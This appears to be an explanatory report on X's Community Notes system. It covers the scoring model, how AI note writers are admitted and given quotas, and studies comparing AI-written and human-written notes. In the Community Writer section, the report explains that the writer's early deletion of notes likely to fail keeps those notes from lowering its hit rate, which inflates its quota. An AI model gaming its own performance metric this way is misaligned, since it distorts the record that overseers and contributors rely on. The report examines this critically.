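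predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A Helpful rating counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The overall mean reflects how generous contributors are in general, and the rater term reflects how generous one contributor is compared with the others. The rater's and the note's viewpoints are positions on a scale from negative to positive. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

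The software uses only contributors' ratings, with no information about their political views, and searches for the values that best predict those ratings. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the resulting scale lines up closely with political ideology, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it.

The note term is the approval left after the software accounts for generous raters and shared viewpoints. Only this term counts towards the display threshold, which was 0.40 in November 2026 according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). Core also requires, among other things, that the note's own viewpoint lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and that helpful ratings outnumber unhelpful ones by a minimum margin.

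In a hypothetical example, 50 contributors rate two notes. Forty of them have a viewpoint of 1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1. The overall mean is 0.2 and all the rater terms are zero. Each note gets 40 Helpful and 10 Not Helpful ratings, so a simple vote would treat them the same:

| | Note liked by one side | Note liked by both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the larger camp | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
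| Helpful ratings from the smaller camp | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Predicted rating, larger camp | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.8 |
| Predicted rating, smaller camp | 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.2 + 0.6 − 0 = 0.8 |
| Result | Stays hidden | Can appear |

The first note's viewpoint explains why one camp liked it and the other disliked it, so its note term is only 0.3. Another thousand supporters from the larger camp wouldn't raise it to 0.40. The second note has no viewpoint to explain its ratings, so all of its extra approval goes into its note term. X's software also penalizes large values, which would lower the two note terms to about 0.25 and 0.47, but the first would still be below 0.40 and the second above it.

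In practice, too, the note term largely determines whether X shows a note. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) re-estimated the model from X's public data and checked how well the note term alone separates notes that X showed from notes that contributors rejected. If you picked one note at random from each group, the shown note would have the higher term 99.3 percent of the time.

### Why a note with few ratings scores low

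The software penalizes large values of the note term (0.15) five times as heavily as large viewpoint values (0.03). According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), it therefore explains as much of the ratings as it can through viewpoints before using the note term. A high note term then means that people with different viewpoints found the note helpful.

The penalty also makes it hard for a note with few ratings to pass. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings, each of which contributes nothing:

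note term = average leftover rating × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of real ratings, and a leftover rating is what remains of a rating after subtracting the overall mean, the rater term and the product of the viewpoints. If the average leftover is 0.6, as for the second note in the example, the note term is 0.21 after five ratings, 0.32 after ten and 0.40 after 18. It rises, even though contributors' opinion of the note stays the same, because the nine imaginary ratings have less effect as real ratings are added. If every rater chose Helpful, the average leftover would be 0.8 and nine ratings would be enough to reach 0.40. This fits X's experience that notes generally need at least ten ratings to appear.

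The rule stops a few lucky or coordinated ratings from putting a note in front of millions of people, but it also holds back many notes that raters liked. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 undecided notes that met all of Core's conditions except the threshold. A third of them had an average leftover rating of at least 0.40 but too few ratings. Most of these will probably never get enough, since 69 percent of those at least 180 days old received no further ratings from established raters after the first three days.

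Under this formula, a mildly favourable rating can hurt a note. Suppose a note scores exactly 0.40 and an average contributor rates it Somewhat Helpful, which counts as 0.5. Subtracting a mean of 0.2 leaves 0.3, which is below 0.40, so the rating pulls the note under the threshold.

Laprevotte proposes a different rule, which publishes a note if its ratings are stronger on eight measures than those of at least five notes that X has already shown. He tested it on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. X had shown 91,670 of them, and his rule would have added 35,945. When both systems showed a note, his showed it a median of 0.9 hours earlier.

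He checked the quality of the additions using ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. About 86 percent of the ratings of the added notes were favourable, nearly the same as for the notes that only X had shown, but lower than the 91 percent for all the notes X had shown. So X could show more notes sooner, but their quality would be somewhat lower.

Since November 2025, X has also used a second scoring program, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after Core has evaluated them. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of Core, only 59 percent of the notes that X showed passed both the 0.40 threshold and the viewpoint condition. One reason is the Gaussian scorer, and another is that the reconstruction reproduces Core only moderately well.

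Because a note needs broad agreement to be published, it is easier to block one than to get one published. In Laprevotte's test of X's rule, one established account could suppress 24.4 percent of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together could get only 4.0 percent of theirs published. He also cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters suppressed helpful notes, and research showing that well-placed accounts can fake agreement across the political divide.

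### How X admits an AI writer

Human contributors begin by rating other people's notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes how they build a "rating impact" score when their ratings match a note's eventual status. An AI writer skips this stage and must pass automatic tests instead.

The operator needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number that doesn't already belong to a contributor. The AI writer then submits trial notes, which contributors don't rate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the three checks that X runs on the 50 most recent ones:

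- At least 95 percent must contain links that work, which means 48 of the 50.
- At least 98 percent must get past a program that detects harassment and abuse, which means 49 of the 50.
- Enough of them must score well on ClaimOpinion, a model that predicts from past ratings whether people will find a note helpful. It looks at whether the note addresses the claims in the post and avoids giving an opinion.

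For the last check, X compares the 50 trial notes with past notes that contributors rated helpful. At least 15 trial notes must score higher than the weakest fifth of those notes, and no more than 15 may score as badly as the weakest twentieth. The bar is fairly low, because up to 35 trial notes may score no better than the weakest fifth.

The checks keep out spam, abuse and rants, but none of them tests whether a note is true, so the contributors have to catch mistakes. A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, and a false sentence can be neutral in tone.

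By mid-2026, 65 accounts had started the process and 32 had published notes for rating. Thirteen of the others never submitted 50 trial notes, five failed the ClaimOpinion check, and 15 passed but published nothing. Nineteen accounts were still active.

People with no connection to X run some of the bots that write notes. Li and Bakker, at MIT, ran one for research. Poynter's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* is a public log of another, which is connected to the journalism institute's media-literacy project. In *World's First AI Community Note*, the independent developer nathanpmyoung planned to search for keywords instead of the post's own wording, which is often slanted and can confuse a language model.

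### How posts reach the AI writers

A human contributor can write a note on any post, but an AI writer has to choose from four lists, which X calls feeds. X fills them mostly on the basis of requests from users, and gives more weight to people whose earlier requests led to helpful notes. The figures are for June 2026:

| Feed | What puts a post in it | Posts a day | Median age of posts | Share of human-written helpful notes whose posts it contains |
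|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several note requests | 428 | 10 hours | 24% |
| Large | Several note requests | 2,308 | 10 hours | 53% |
| XL | One note request | 6,489 | 9 hours | 70% |
| XXL | One indirect sign of doubt, such as asking Grok | 24,389 | 3 hours | 73% |

Posts usually enter the XXL feed first and move to the smaller feeds as more people ask for a note. The Small feed is the easiest to work with because many of its posts need a note. But a post is typically ten hours old by the time it gets there, and has often done most of its spreading. A late note also gets fewer ratings, which pulls its score towards zero. Posts appear much sooner in the XXL feed, where a tenth are no more than nine minutes old, but most of the posts there don't need a note.

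New AI writers can use only the Small feed. To get the Large and XL feeds, a writer must have written 100 notes, have a hit rate of at least 5 percent, and have had no more than 10 percent of its notes rated unhelpful. For the XXL feed, it must also have had at least 100 more notes rated helpful than unhelpful in the past 90 days.

### How the quota follows the hit rate

X limits how many notes each AI writer may submit a day. The limit depends on the hit rate:

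hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) ÷ all notes

An AI writer's hit rate is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes, including undecided ones. A writer with 30 helpful, 6 unhelpful and 164 undecided notes has a hit rate of (30 − 6) ÷ 200 = 12 percent. For hit rates between 10 and 15 percent, the daily limit is 50 notes plus 30 for every percentage point above 10, so this writer may submit 110 notes a day.

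| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 12% | 110 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10 to 20 percent multiplies the daily limit by ten. An AI writer can raise its limit by submitting only its best drafts, but it soon loses most of its quota if it sends contributors many mediocre notes. An AI writer with the record of the average human contributor, whose helpful notes barely outnumber the unhelpful ones, could submit about five notes a day.

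X calculates the hit rate over the last 14 days and over the last 100 notes, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that covering obscure posts doesn't lower a writer's rate. X also limits how suddenly a writer can increase its output. A writer that has averaged 15 notes a day may submit at most 75, whatever its hit rate. If three of a writer's last five decided notes were unhelpful, its limit falls to five a day, and if eight of the last ten were, it falls to two.

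### X's own Community Writer

The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which belongs to X's parent company, SpaceXAI. In June 2026 it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of the notes that X showed. In the independent tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, the daily share of helpful notes written by any AI writer, alone or with people, peaked at 58.8 percent on 5 May 2026.

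The Community Writer first selects posts using a model that estimates each post's chance of ending up with a helpful note. The model considers the post's text, views, reposts and age, as well as the author's followers and history of notes. Only 17 percent of posts in the XXL feed pass. The model also discards about a quarter of the posts in that feed on which human contributors wrote a successful note. Some of the discarded posts have too few viewers to attract ten ratings, so a false claim that few people see may never get a note.

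Two versions of Grok then research each remaining post. One is the general model Grok 4.20 with detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, has extra training on Community Notes data to write the kind of notes people have found helpful. Both can search the web and X and examine images and video, and either can decide that the post needs no note. Each model writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best one.

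Next, the drafts go through several filters. One predicts whether contributors will find the note helpful, with a lower threshold when more users have asked for a note. Another compares the draft with the latest 100 successful and 100 failed notes to avoid repeating a mistake. A third compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources. For the flood video, the source would have to contain exactly the same footage, because a page about a similar flood would not be enough.

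These filters reject most drafts. In four weeks the XXL feed supplied 682,889 posts, of which 116,649 passed the first model. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981. Contributors' ratings made a note visible on 946 of those posts.

After submitting a note, the Community Writer checks for new ratings every minute. From the third rating onwards, another model estimates whether the note is likely to fail, based on how many raters of each viewpoint approved and what they criticized, such as weak sources. If failure is likely, the Community Writer deletes the note. It can also submit an improved version one hour and three hours after the first, as long as the new text is meaningfully different.

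Miller and colleagues present deletion as a way to save contributors' time, but it also protects the AI writer's quota. A deleted note still counts toward the total number of notes but can no longer be subtracted as unhelpful. If the writer in the earlier example had deleted two of its six unhelpful notes in time, its hit rate would have been 13 percent instead of 12, and it could have submitted 140 notes a day instead of 110. Other AI writers can do this only if they have earned access to live ratings, which requires the same record as the XXL feed.

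Almost every stage of this process aims for approval from contributors, which is a good but imperfect guide to accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and others, which found that 97 percent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, not software trained to please raters.

Since February 2026, contributors have also been able to request a note from Grok through a feature called Collaborative Notes. Grok drafts the note, and other contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that X may later offer the same process to other AI writers.

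### One company on both sides

Human raters decide which notes X shows, whether a person or an AI wrote them. An AI writer can find posts, test drafts, submit and delete notes, and read ratings, but it cannot rate notes through the programme. The Community Writer's notes go through the same scoring as everyone else's.

SpaceXAI runs both the platform and the largest AI writer on it. It sets the threshold, the admission checks, the feeds and the quotas, and each of these helps or hurts its own writer. The main source on the system is an account by Miller and colleagues, who all work for the company.

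They offer several safeguards. The Community Writer uses only the tools that X gives every AI writer and faces the same tests and quotas. X publishes the scoring program and the ratings so outsiders can check the results, as Laprevotte did. X has also released the Community Writer's code.

These safeguards don't make the competition equal. The quota applies to each account, and the Community Writer uses several. It submitted notes on about 1,430 posts a day in June 2026, nearly three times the maximum for one account. Other operators may also run several accounts, but few could afford to research thousands of posts a day. X's rules also forbid developers from training a foundation model on content obtained through its programming tools, so a rival might be unable to build an equivalent of CN Grok.

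## How raters judge AI-written notes against human ones

On X, the same volunteers rate AI-written and human-written notes, and the same software scores them, no matter who built the AI writer. X publishes the ratings, but two studies covering the same winter reached opposite results. One found that X showed a smaller share of AI notes than of human notes, and the other found that it showed a share of AI notes twice as large as that of human notes. Both findings are correct, and they differ largely because the studies compared AI notes with different sets of human notes.

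### One AI writer on 1,597 posts

From 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, Li and Bakker ran an AI writer that submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. For each candidate post, a version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence and for signs that readers were treating the post as a joke. GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It skipped 29.0 percent of candidate posts because they didn't seem misleading and another 6.9 percent because there was too little evidence.

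People wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts. Together the AI and human notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors. Li and Bakker divided the contributors into left, centre and right by their viewpoint value in X's scoring model, and calculated the average share of ratings that each kind of note received:

| Raters | Helpful, AI notes | Helpful, human notes | Not helpful, AI notes | Not helpful, human notes |
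|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes, but the right preferred them by the smallest margin. Li and Bakker also fitted a model to the individual ratings, which run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). In this model, the gap between AI and human notes depends on the rater's viewpoint:

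AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × viewpoint − 0.190 × viewpoint²

A rater in the centre, with a viewpoint of 0, gives AI notes 0.104 points more than human notes. The advantage is 0.100 at −0.5, on the left, but 0.013 at 0.5, on the right. It falls to zero at about −1.0 on the left and 0.55 on the right, and beyond those points the model predicts that raters prefer human notes. The predictions for the most extreme raters are the least reliable because they depend heavily on the shape of the curve, which has to bend down somewhere.

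A simpler version of the model, which sorts raters into three groups instead of fitting a curve, gives an advantage of 0.098 in the centre, 0.095 on the left and 0.012 on the right. The table shows a much larger advantage on the right, probably because it counts every note equally, however few ratings it received. The safest reading is that the left and centre clearly preferred this writer's notes to human ones, and that the right liked them about as much or slightly more.

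The preference for AI notes was also modest. When contributors rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating in 71.0 percent of comparisons, preferred the AI note in 15.8 percent and preferred the human note in 13.2 percent.

### Why X showed fewer of its notes

Although the AI notes got better ratings, X showed 13.07 percent of them, against 18.02 percent of the human notes. Contributors rejected 1.12 percent of the AI notes and 4.13 percent of the human ones.

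X let the AI writer work on a post only after enough users had flagged the post as misleading, whereas people could write notes at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0 percent of the human notes were older than the AI note. Older notes had more time to collect ratings, and the typical human note received 51 ratings while the typical AI note received 22.

X's scoring pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. In Laprevotte's formula, a note with 51 ratings reaches the display threshold of 0.40 if its average leftover rating is about 0.47, while a note with 22 ratings needs about 0.56. The typical AI note, which had fewer ratings, therefore had to please its raters more than the typical human note to be displayed.

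Li and Bakker repeated the comparison on narrower sets of notes to see whether the gap would close:

| Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Only posts with both kinds of note | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Written within 30 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 20.7% |
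| Written within 60 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

AI notes trail human ones by just as much on posts with both kinds of note, so the AI writer's coverage of posts without human notes doesn't explain the gap. But the gap almost disappears among notes with at least 30 ratings and among notes written at about the same time. The timing comparison is fairer but small, since only 102 AI notes had a human counterpart written within half an hour.

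For their main test of whole notes, Li and Bakker took 663 posts, kept only the ratings from "common raters", contributors who had rated every note on a post, and reran X's scoring. All the notes on a post now had the same raters, so an early note no longer benefited from a larger audience. The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

This analysis supports the claim that contributors found the AI notes slightly more helpful, but it can't show that more AI notes would have appeared. With only about eight ratings each, almost no notes reached the threshold (2.40 percent of AI notes and 1.89 percent of human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Contributors may also have read one note before rating the other, and Li and Bakker don't know in which order. A contributor who had just learned from a human note that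 a video was old might have found the AI note redundant, or more convincing.

### Seven months of notes from every writer

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, studied all 423,915 notes in X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI writers wrote 31,464 of them. X showed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the rest.

R Street thought that these rates understated the quality of notes, because most notes never get a decision. It therefore calculated a second measure:

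verdict success rate = notes rated helpful ÷ (notes rated helpful + notes rated unhelpful)

Among notes that got a decision, the success rate is 88.8 percent for AI notes (5,673 of 6,391) and 68.5 percent for human notes (35,118 of 51,248). Leaving out undecided notes avoids penalizing a writer for notes that nobody rated, but it also excludes notes that many people rated and only one side liked. A writer can therefore have a high success rate mainly because contributors seldom reject its notes outright.

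The same measure can be worked out for Li and Bakker's notes from their published figures:

| Notes | Shown | Rejected | Verdict success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, AI | 13.1% | 1.1% | 92% |
| Li and Bakker, human | 18.0% | 4.1% | 81% |
| R Street, AI | 18.0% | 2.3% | 89% |
| R Street, human | 8.9% | 4.1% | 69% |

AI notes do better than human notes on verdict success in both studies. The share of notes shown changes most for human notes, falling from 18.0 percent in one study to 8.9 percent in the other.

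### Which human notes make the comparison

Li and Bakker looked only at human notes on posts that their AI writer had also covered. Many users had already flagged those posts, so the notes had an interested audience and addressed claims that people doubted. R Street counted human notes on whatever posts people chose to write about, including posts that hardly anyone saw.

The number of ratings doesn't explain this difference. Miller and colleagues, who work for X's parent company, report that contributors rated 10.4 percent of human notes helpful in June 2026, leaving out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. Among Li and Bakker's human notes with at least ten ratings, the figure was 20.9 percent. The months differ, but the most likely reason for a gap that large is that the notes were written on different posts. The difference in posts also explains how Li and Bakker's AI writer could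 do worse than people writing notes on the same posts and still have a higher share of its notes shown than 84.7 percent of human writers.

R Street's human group is mixed in other ways. In 17.6 percent of the human notes, the writer argued that the post was not misleading, which AI writers can't do. The group probably also includes notes by a bot, because R Street identified AI writers by their enrolment in X's programme for them. According to *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025), an account called Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe had written more than 50,000 notes in a year warning people about deceptive websites, without using that programme. If X seldom shows this account's notes, they lower the human group's rate.

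Selection also raises the AI group's average, because X lets AI writers with good records submit far more notes, and those notes dominate the average. The seven largest AI writers in R Street's data had between 16.9 and 23.5 percent of their notes shown, each a higher share than Li and Bakker's writer. Two small AI writers had verdict success rates of 31.6 and 46.2 percent, well below the human average.

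The doubling R Street found is therefore good evidence that AI writers produce a better mix of notes than people do. Part of that comes from skill in choosing posts, which is useful because it saves contributors' time. R Street calls the result a quality advantage, but its data can't show that an AI note beats a human note on the same post. Li and Bakker's comparison is better for that question, and it suggests that AI notes have a small advantage in ratings and no clear advantage in the share of notes shown.

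R Street estimated that 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings for a decision would succeed if contributors rated them. This estimate is uncertain because it assumes that those notes are as good as the ones that attracted enough ratings, but contributors choose which notes to rate and may well skip the ones that seem pointless.

### X's figures for its own writer

Miller and colleagues' figures cover one AI writer, X's own Community Writer, from 2 to 29 June 2026. It wrote 41 percent of the notes proposed and 52 percent of those shown. Its notes received only 22 percent of contributors' ratings but 55 percent of all views of shown notes.

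These shares are much larger than the 13.9 percent of shown notes that all AI writers together wrote in R Street's data. The programme grew quickly between the two datasets. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* puts the share of eight AI writers at 50.3 percent in early May.

The Community Writer's notes were about 1.6 times as likely to appear as everyone else's and received about 40 percent as many ratings each, so the other writers' notes needed nearly four times as many ratings for every note shown. R Street had found a similar pattern among all AI writers, with 304 ratings per shown note against 908 for human notes. About two thirds of that advantage comes from AI notes being shown more often, and the rest from their having fewer ratings each.

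A note can get few ratings because it appeared after people stopped reading the post, so a low number of ratings per note doesn't necessarily show efficiency. The Community Writer's early deletions save contributors' time, but they also account for part of its advantage.

To compare writers more fairly, Miller and colleagues looked at notes that contributors had decided on, that their writers had deleted, or that had received a minimum number of ratings. The Community Writer had the highest share of helpful notes, but its lead over the other AI writers was barely statistically significant (p = 0.037). They also calculated how often a contributor's rating went to a note that X ended up showing. This was 29 percent for the Community Writer's notes and 17 percent for notes by top human writers, a status that only 3.5 percent of active human writers have earned.

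The Community Writer isn't held back by lateness as Li and Bakker's writer was. On 60 percent of the posts that also had a note from someone else, its note came first, not counting notes it later deleted. It was early because it reads X's largest and fastest list of posts. AI writers therefore aren't inherently late, and Li and Bakker's figure for the share of notes shown may already be out of date.

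Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adjust for the lists each writer used or what each writer cost to run. Their comparison with people has the same problem as R Street's, because human contributors write on any post they like. They were also evaluating their own product. Their figures are useful for showing how much the Community Writer produces and how little of contributors' time it uses, but they don't establish whether its notes are better than human notes on the same posts.

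### Good sources and unnecessary notes

Contributors can tick reasons for their ratings, and both independent studies found similar reasons. Li and Bakker found that, on posts with both kinds of note, raters praised the sources in 58.2 percent of favourable ratings of AI notes and 51.2 percent of those of human notes. Among less favourable ratings, raters called the note argumentative or biased in 15.4 percent of those for AI notes and 22.3 percent of those for human notes.

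AI and human note writers use different sources. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes, while people cited it in 1.6 percent. People most often cited X itself, in 18.7 percent of their notes, compared with 4.2 percent of the AI's. In an independent rating of news outlets, the AI's sources scored 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting and the human sources 3.21, but the rating covered only 57.9 percent of the AI's links and 38.4 percent of the human ones.

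AI notes did worse on one complaint, that the note wasn't needed. Raters gave this reason in 36.6 percent of less favourable ratings of AI notes, against 25.7 percent for human notes. In one of R Street's examples, an AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke about popular culture. In another, the note pointed out that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what was said there. R Street estimates that contributors spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes that they considered unnecessary.

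Studies differ on whether AI writers handle fake images better than people do. In R Street's data, AI writers labeled posts as containing manipulated media in 39.4 percent of their notes, against 13.3 percent for people, and R Street suggests that AI has a natural advantage in detecting it. But the label records only the writer's allegation, not whether the media was in fact manipulated. Li and Bakker found no clear advantage for their AI writer on AI-generated content, though they note that it had no tool for detecting such content. People later wrote notes on 73 percent of the posts with AI-generated content that it had given up on for lack of evidence. Its largest advantages were on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find.

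### Merging human notes into a Supernote

An AI can also help with notes that people have already written. In one example from 2024, a post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if re-elected. One proposed note said he had no authority to do this, and another said his administration planned to keep medical debt out of credit reports. Neither had enough ratings to appear.

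*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines existing notes into one. GPT-4o-mini writes 100 versions, each from a different selection of the notes. A second model, trained on 2.1 million past ratings, predicts how each member of a randomly drawn jury of real contributors would rate each version. The system then applies X's bridging method to these simulated ratings. It discards versions that are too long, express opinions or add new links, and picks the one with the highest score. In 70 percent of cases in a test on past posts, the simulated jury identified the note that contributors had rated highest, compared with 36 percent for guessing.

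The team then showed 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, 12 posts each from a set of 100. Participants, who didn't know which note was which, preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2 percent of the time. In a follow-up, 20 people preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen AI summary from the same system 61.5 percent of the time. The simulated jury therefore helped, but merging the notes probably accounted for much of the gain.

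The choice of posts favoured the Supernotes. De and colleagues included a post only if their own model predicted that its Supernote would beat the best existing note and score above 0.40. The result shows that people agreed with the model's predictions on those posts, but not that a Supernote would win on an average post. When the team ran participants' ratings through X's scoring, the Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24, so the typical Supernote would still have been hidden. Each had only about five ratings, which may have lowered the scores.

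A Supernote also arrives late by design. In the experiment, the system waited until an hour after the third human note, and by then much of the post's spread may already have happened.

### An AI draft that contributors revise

X's Collaborative Notes reverse the division of labour, with Grok drafting notes and contributors improving them. De, who led the work on Supernotes, studied the feature's first three months with another team in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts and 211,850 ratings and suggestions, up to 5 May 2026.

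Of 10,458 written suggestions, about 40 percent disputed a claim, 21 percent were about whether the post needed a note under X's policies, 16 percent asked for more context, and 4.8 percent objected to the use of AI. Nearly half of the suggestions included no link, factual claim or anything else that could be checked.

Grok adopted criticism of sources most often (37.7 percent of such suggestions), followed by editing advice (31.3 percent). It adopted only 1.2 percent of suggestions that expressed a moral or personal judgment. This makes sense if the aim is a neutral note, but it means contributors have little influence on anything except facts and wording.

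Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and notes with seven or more versions improved the most. De and colleagues conclude that human feedback makes the notes more helpful. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group of drafts that Grok revised without feedback. X also replaces a draft more readily when contributors have rated it unhelpful. Some drafts score low only because their few raters happened to be critical, and the next version will tend to score higher even if it is no better. In the analysis of 285 revisions, a draft that started 0.10 points lower gained about 0.067 points more, a pattern that such chance differences would produce. A fair test would randomly withhold contributors' suggestions from Grok on some posts.

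X showed only 1.8 percent of Collaborative Notes, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes from the same period. If the 1.8 percent counts every version of a note separately, the share of posts that ended up with a visible note could be as high as about 3.3 percent.

The most likely cause is a shortage of ratings. The typical Collaborative Note had five raters across all its versions, fewer than the ten or so that a note generally needs. X treats each new version as a new note, so its ratings start from zero, and only 40.9 percent of those who rated the first version returned to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some earlier ratings forward, using contributors who rated both versions to estimate how the other raters' opinions would have changed.

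Collaborative Notes may also be attached to harder or more obscure posts, since 76.5 percent of the posts with one had no other proposed note. A low success rate can reflect the choice of posts as much as the quality of the writing, as in the comparison between R Street and Li and Bakker. But 65.9 percent of the posts on which X showed a Collaborative Note had no other helpful note.

### Agreement is not accuracy

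A helpful rating means a contributor thinks the note is worth showing. Helpful ratings from contributors who usually disagree are evidence that the note isn't partisan, but those contributors can make the same mistake. Li and Bakker, R Street and X's team did not check whether the notes were true.

Based on R Street's figures, contributors marked the note incorrect in about 10 percent of all ratings of AI notes and 11 percent of all ratings of human notes. This is rough evidence that they thought the two kinds of note about equally accurate, and that the AI's advantage lay more in its tone and sources.

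Those strengths could make an error harder to notice. Suppose an AI-written note dates a flood video to 2019 and links to a real Reuters report about a different flood. A contributor who doesn't open the link will see a calm sentence and a respected source. The same mistake in a person's angry note without a link would probably get more scrutiny.

Research cited by Laprevotte gives some reason to trust contributors' judgment. In these studies, small, politically balanced crowds matched professional fact-checkers, and Community Notes and fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed. But he also cites evidence that contributors disproportionately flag and rate posts they disagree with. Much of this research predates AI writers.

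Contributors have caught some serious mistakes. They voted down AI notes that treated Donald Trump as a private citizen during his second term, according to CJR. In October 2025 another AI writer wrongly claimed that a new MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. Contributors never approved the note, but people shared screenshots of the draft, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted. The rating system can keep a false note from appearing under a post, but contributors can still see and copy the draft.

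Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* and found them cautious. The fact-checkers see Community Notes and AI writers as support for their work, not a replacement. Fact-checkers would also be well placed to settle how accurate AI and human notes are, by checking a random sample of the notes X has shown without knowing who wrote each one.

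## What a shown note does to posts, replies and volunteers

Contributors' ratings decide which notes appear. Most of the evidence on how those notes affect the way people treat a post concerns notes that people wrote. The main studies of sharing, replies and trust use notes from 2024 or earlier, before X admitted its first AI writer in September 2025.

### Reposts before and after the note

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) estimate that a note cuts later reposts by 61.2 percent, compared with 62.0 percent in their 2024 preprint. The reduction grows from 36.3 percent in the first hour after the note appears to 67.4 percent in the twelfth.

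Slaughter and colleagues estimated the fall at only 46.1 percent, but they looked at posts from March to June 2023, for which the other team's estimates lie between 45.6 and 55.2 percent. In the preprint, Chuai and colleagues estimated that the effect grew as the programme matured, from 24.5 percent in the first month to 70.5 percent after 21 months.

The two teams also built their comparisons differently. Chuai's team used matched pairs of posts, while Slaughter's used synthetic controls, which drew on the 1,000 unnoted posts most similar to each noted post and up to 12 hours of the noted post's history. A mistake in one method need not affect the other, so the rough agreement between their results is reassuring.

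Chuai's estimate also leaves out many of the slowest notes, because the team's records stop 36 hours after a post goes up and the method needs 12 hours of data after the note appears. The comparison seems to include only about 20,000 of the 36,082 posts with a shown note, so the 61.2 percent figure applies mostly to notes that appeared within a day.

### Why late notes achieve little

A note's effect on a post's total depends on how much of the spreading is still to come:

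fall in total reposts = fall in reposts after the note × share of reposts still to come

Slaughter and colleagues split the noted posts into four equal groups by how quickly the note appeared. The third column of the table follows from their figures and the equation:

| Note appeared after | Fall in reposts after the note | Share of reposts still to come | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
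| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 50% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 28% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 11% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 2% | 0.1% |

A note's effect on later reposts weakens only a little over the first two days. Most of the loss comes from the third column. The groups may differ in other ways, since volunteers can probably debunk some kinds of claims faster than others.

In Chuai's data, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but a typical noted post got half of its first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. Notes lowered the repost total by 14.9 percent on average. In a simulation where every note appeared two hours after the post, the reduction was 52.3 percent.

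*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) compared engagement before and after X expanded the programme and found no drop that could be credited to the notes, possibly because they appeared too late. The effect of each note was also weakest in those months.

Very late notes can draw people back to an old post. Among posts that waited more than 47 hours for a note, views grew 13.6 percent more than expected after the note appeared, and replies grew 27.0 percent more. Likes grew 22.2 percent less than expected, so the extra visitors don't seem to have approved of the post.

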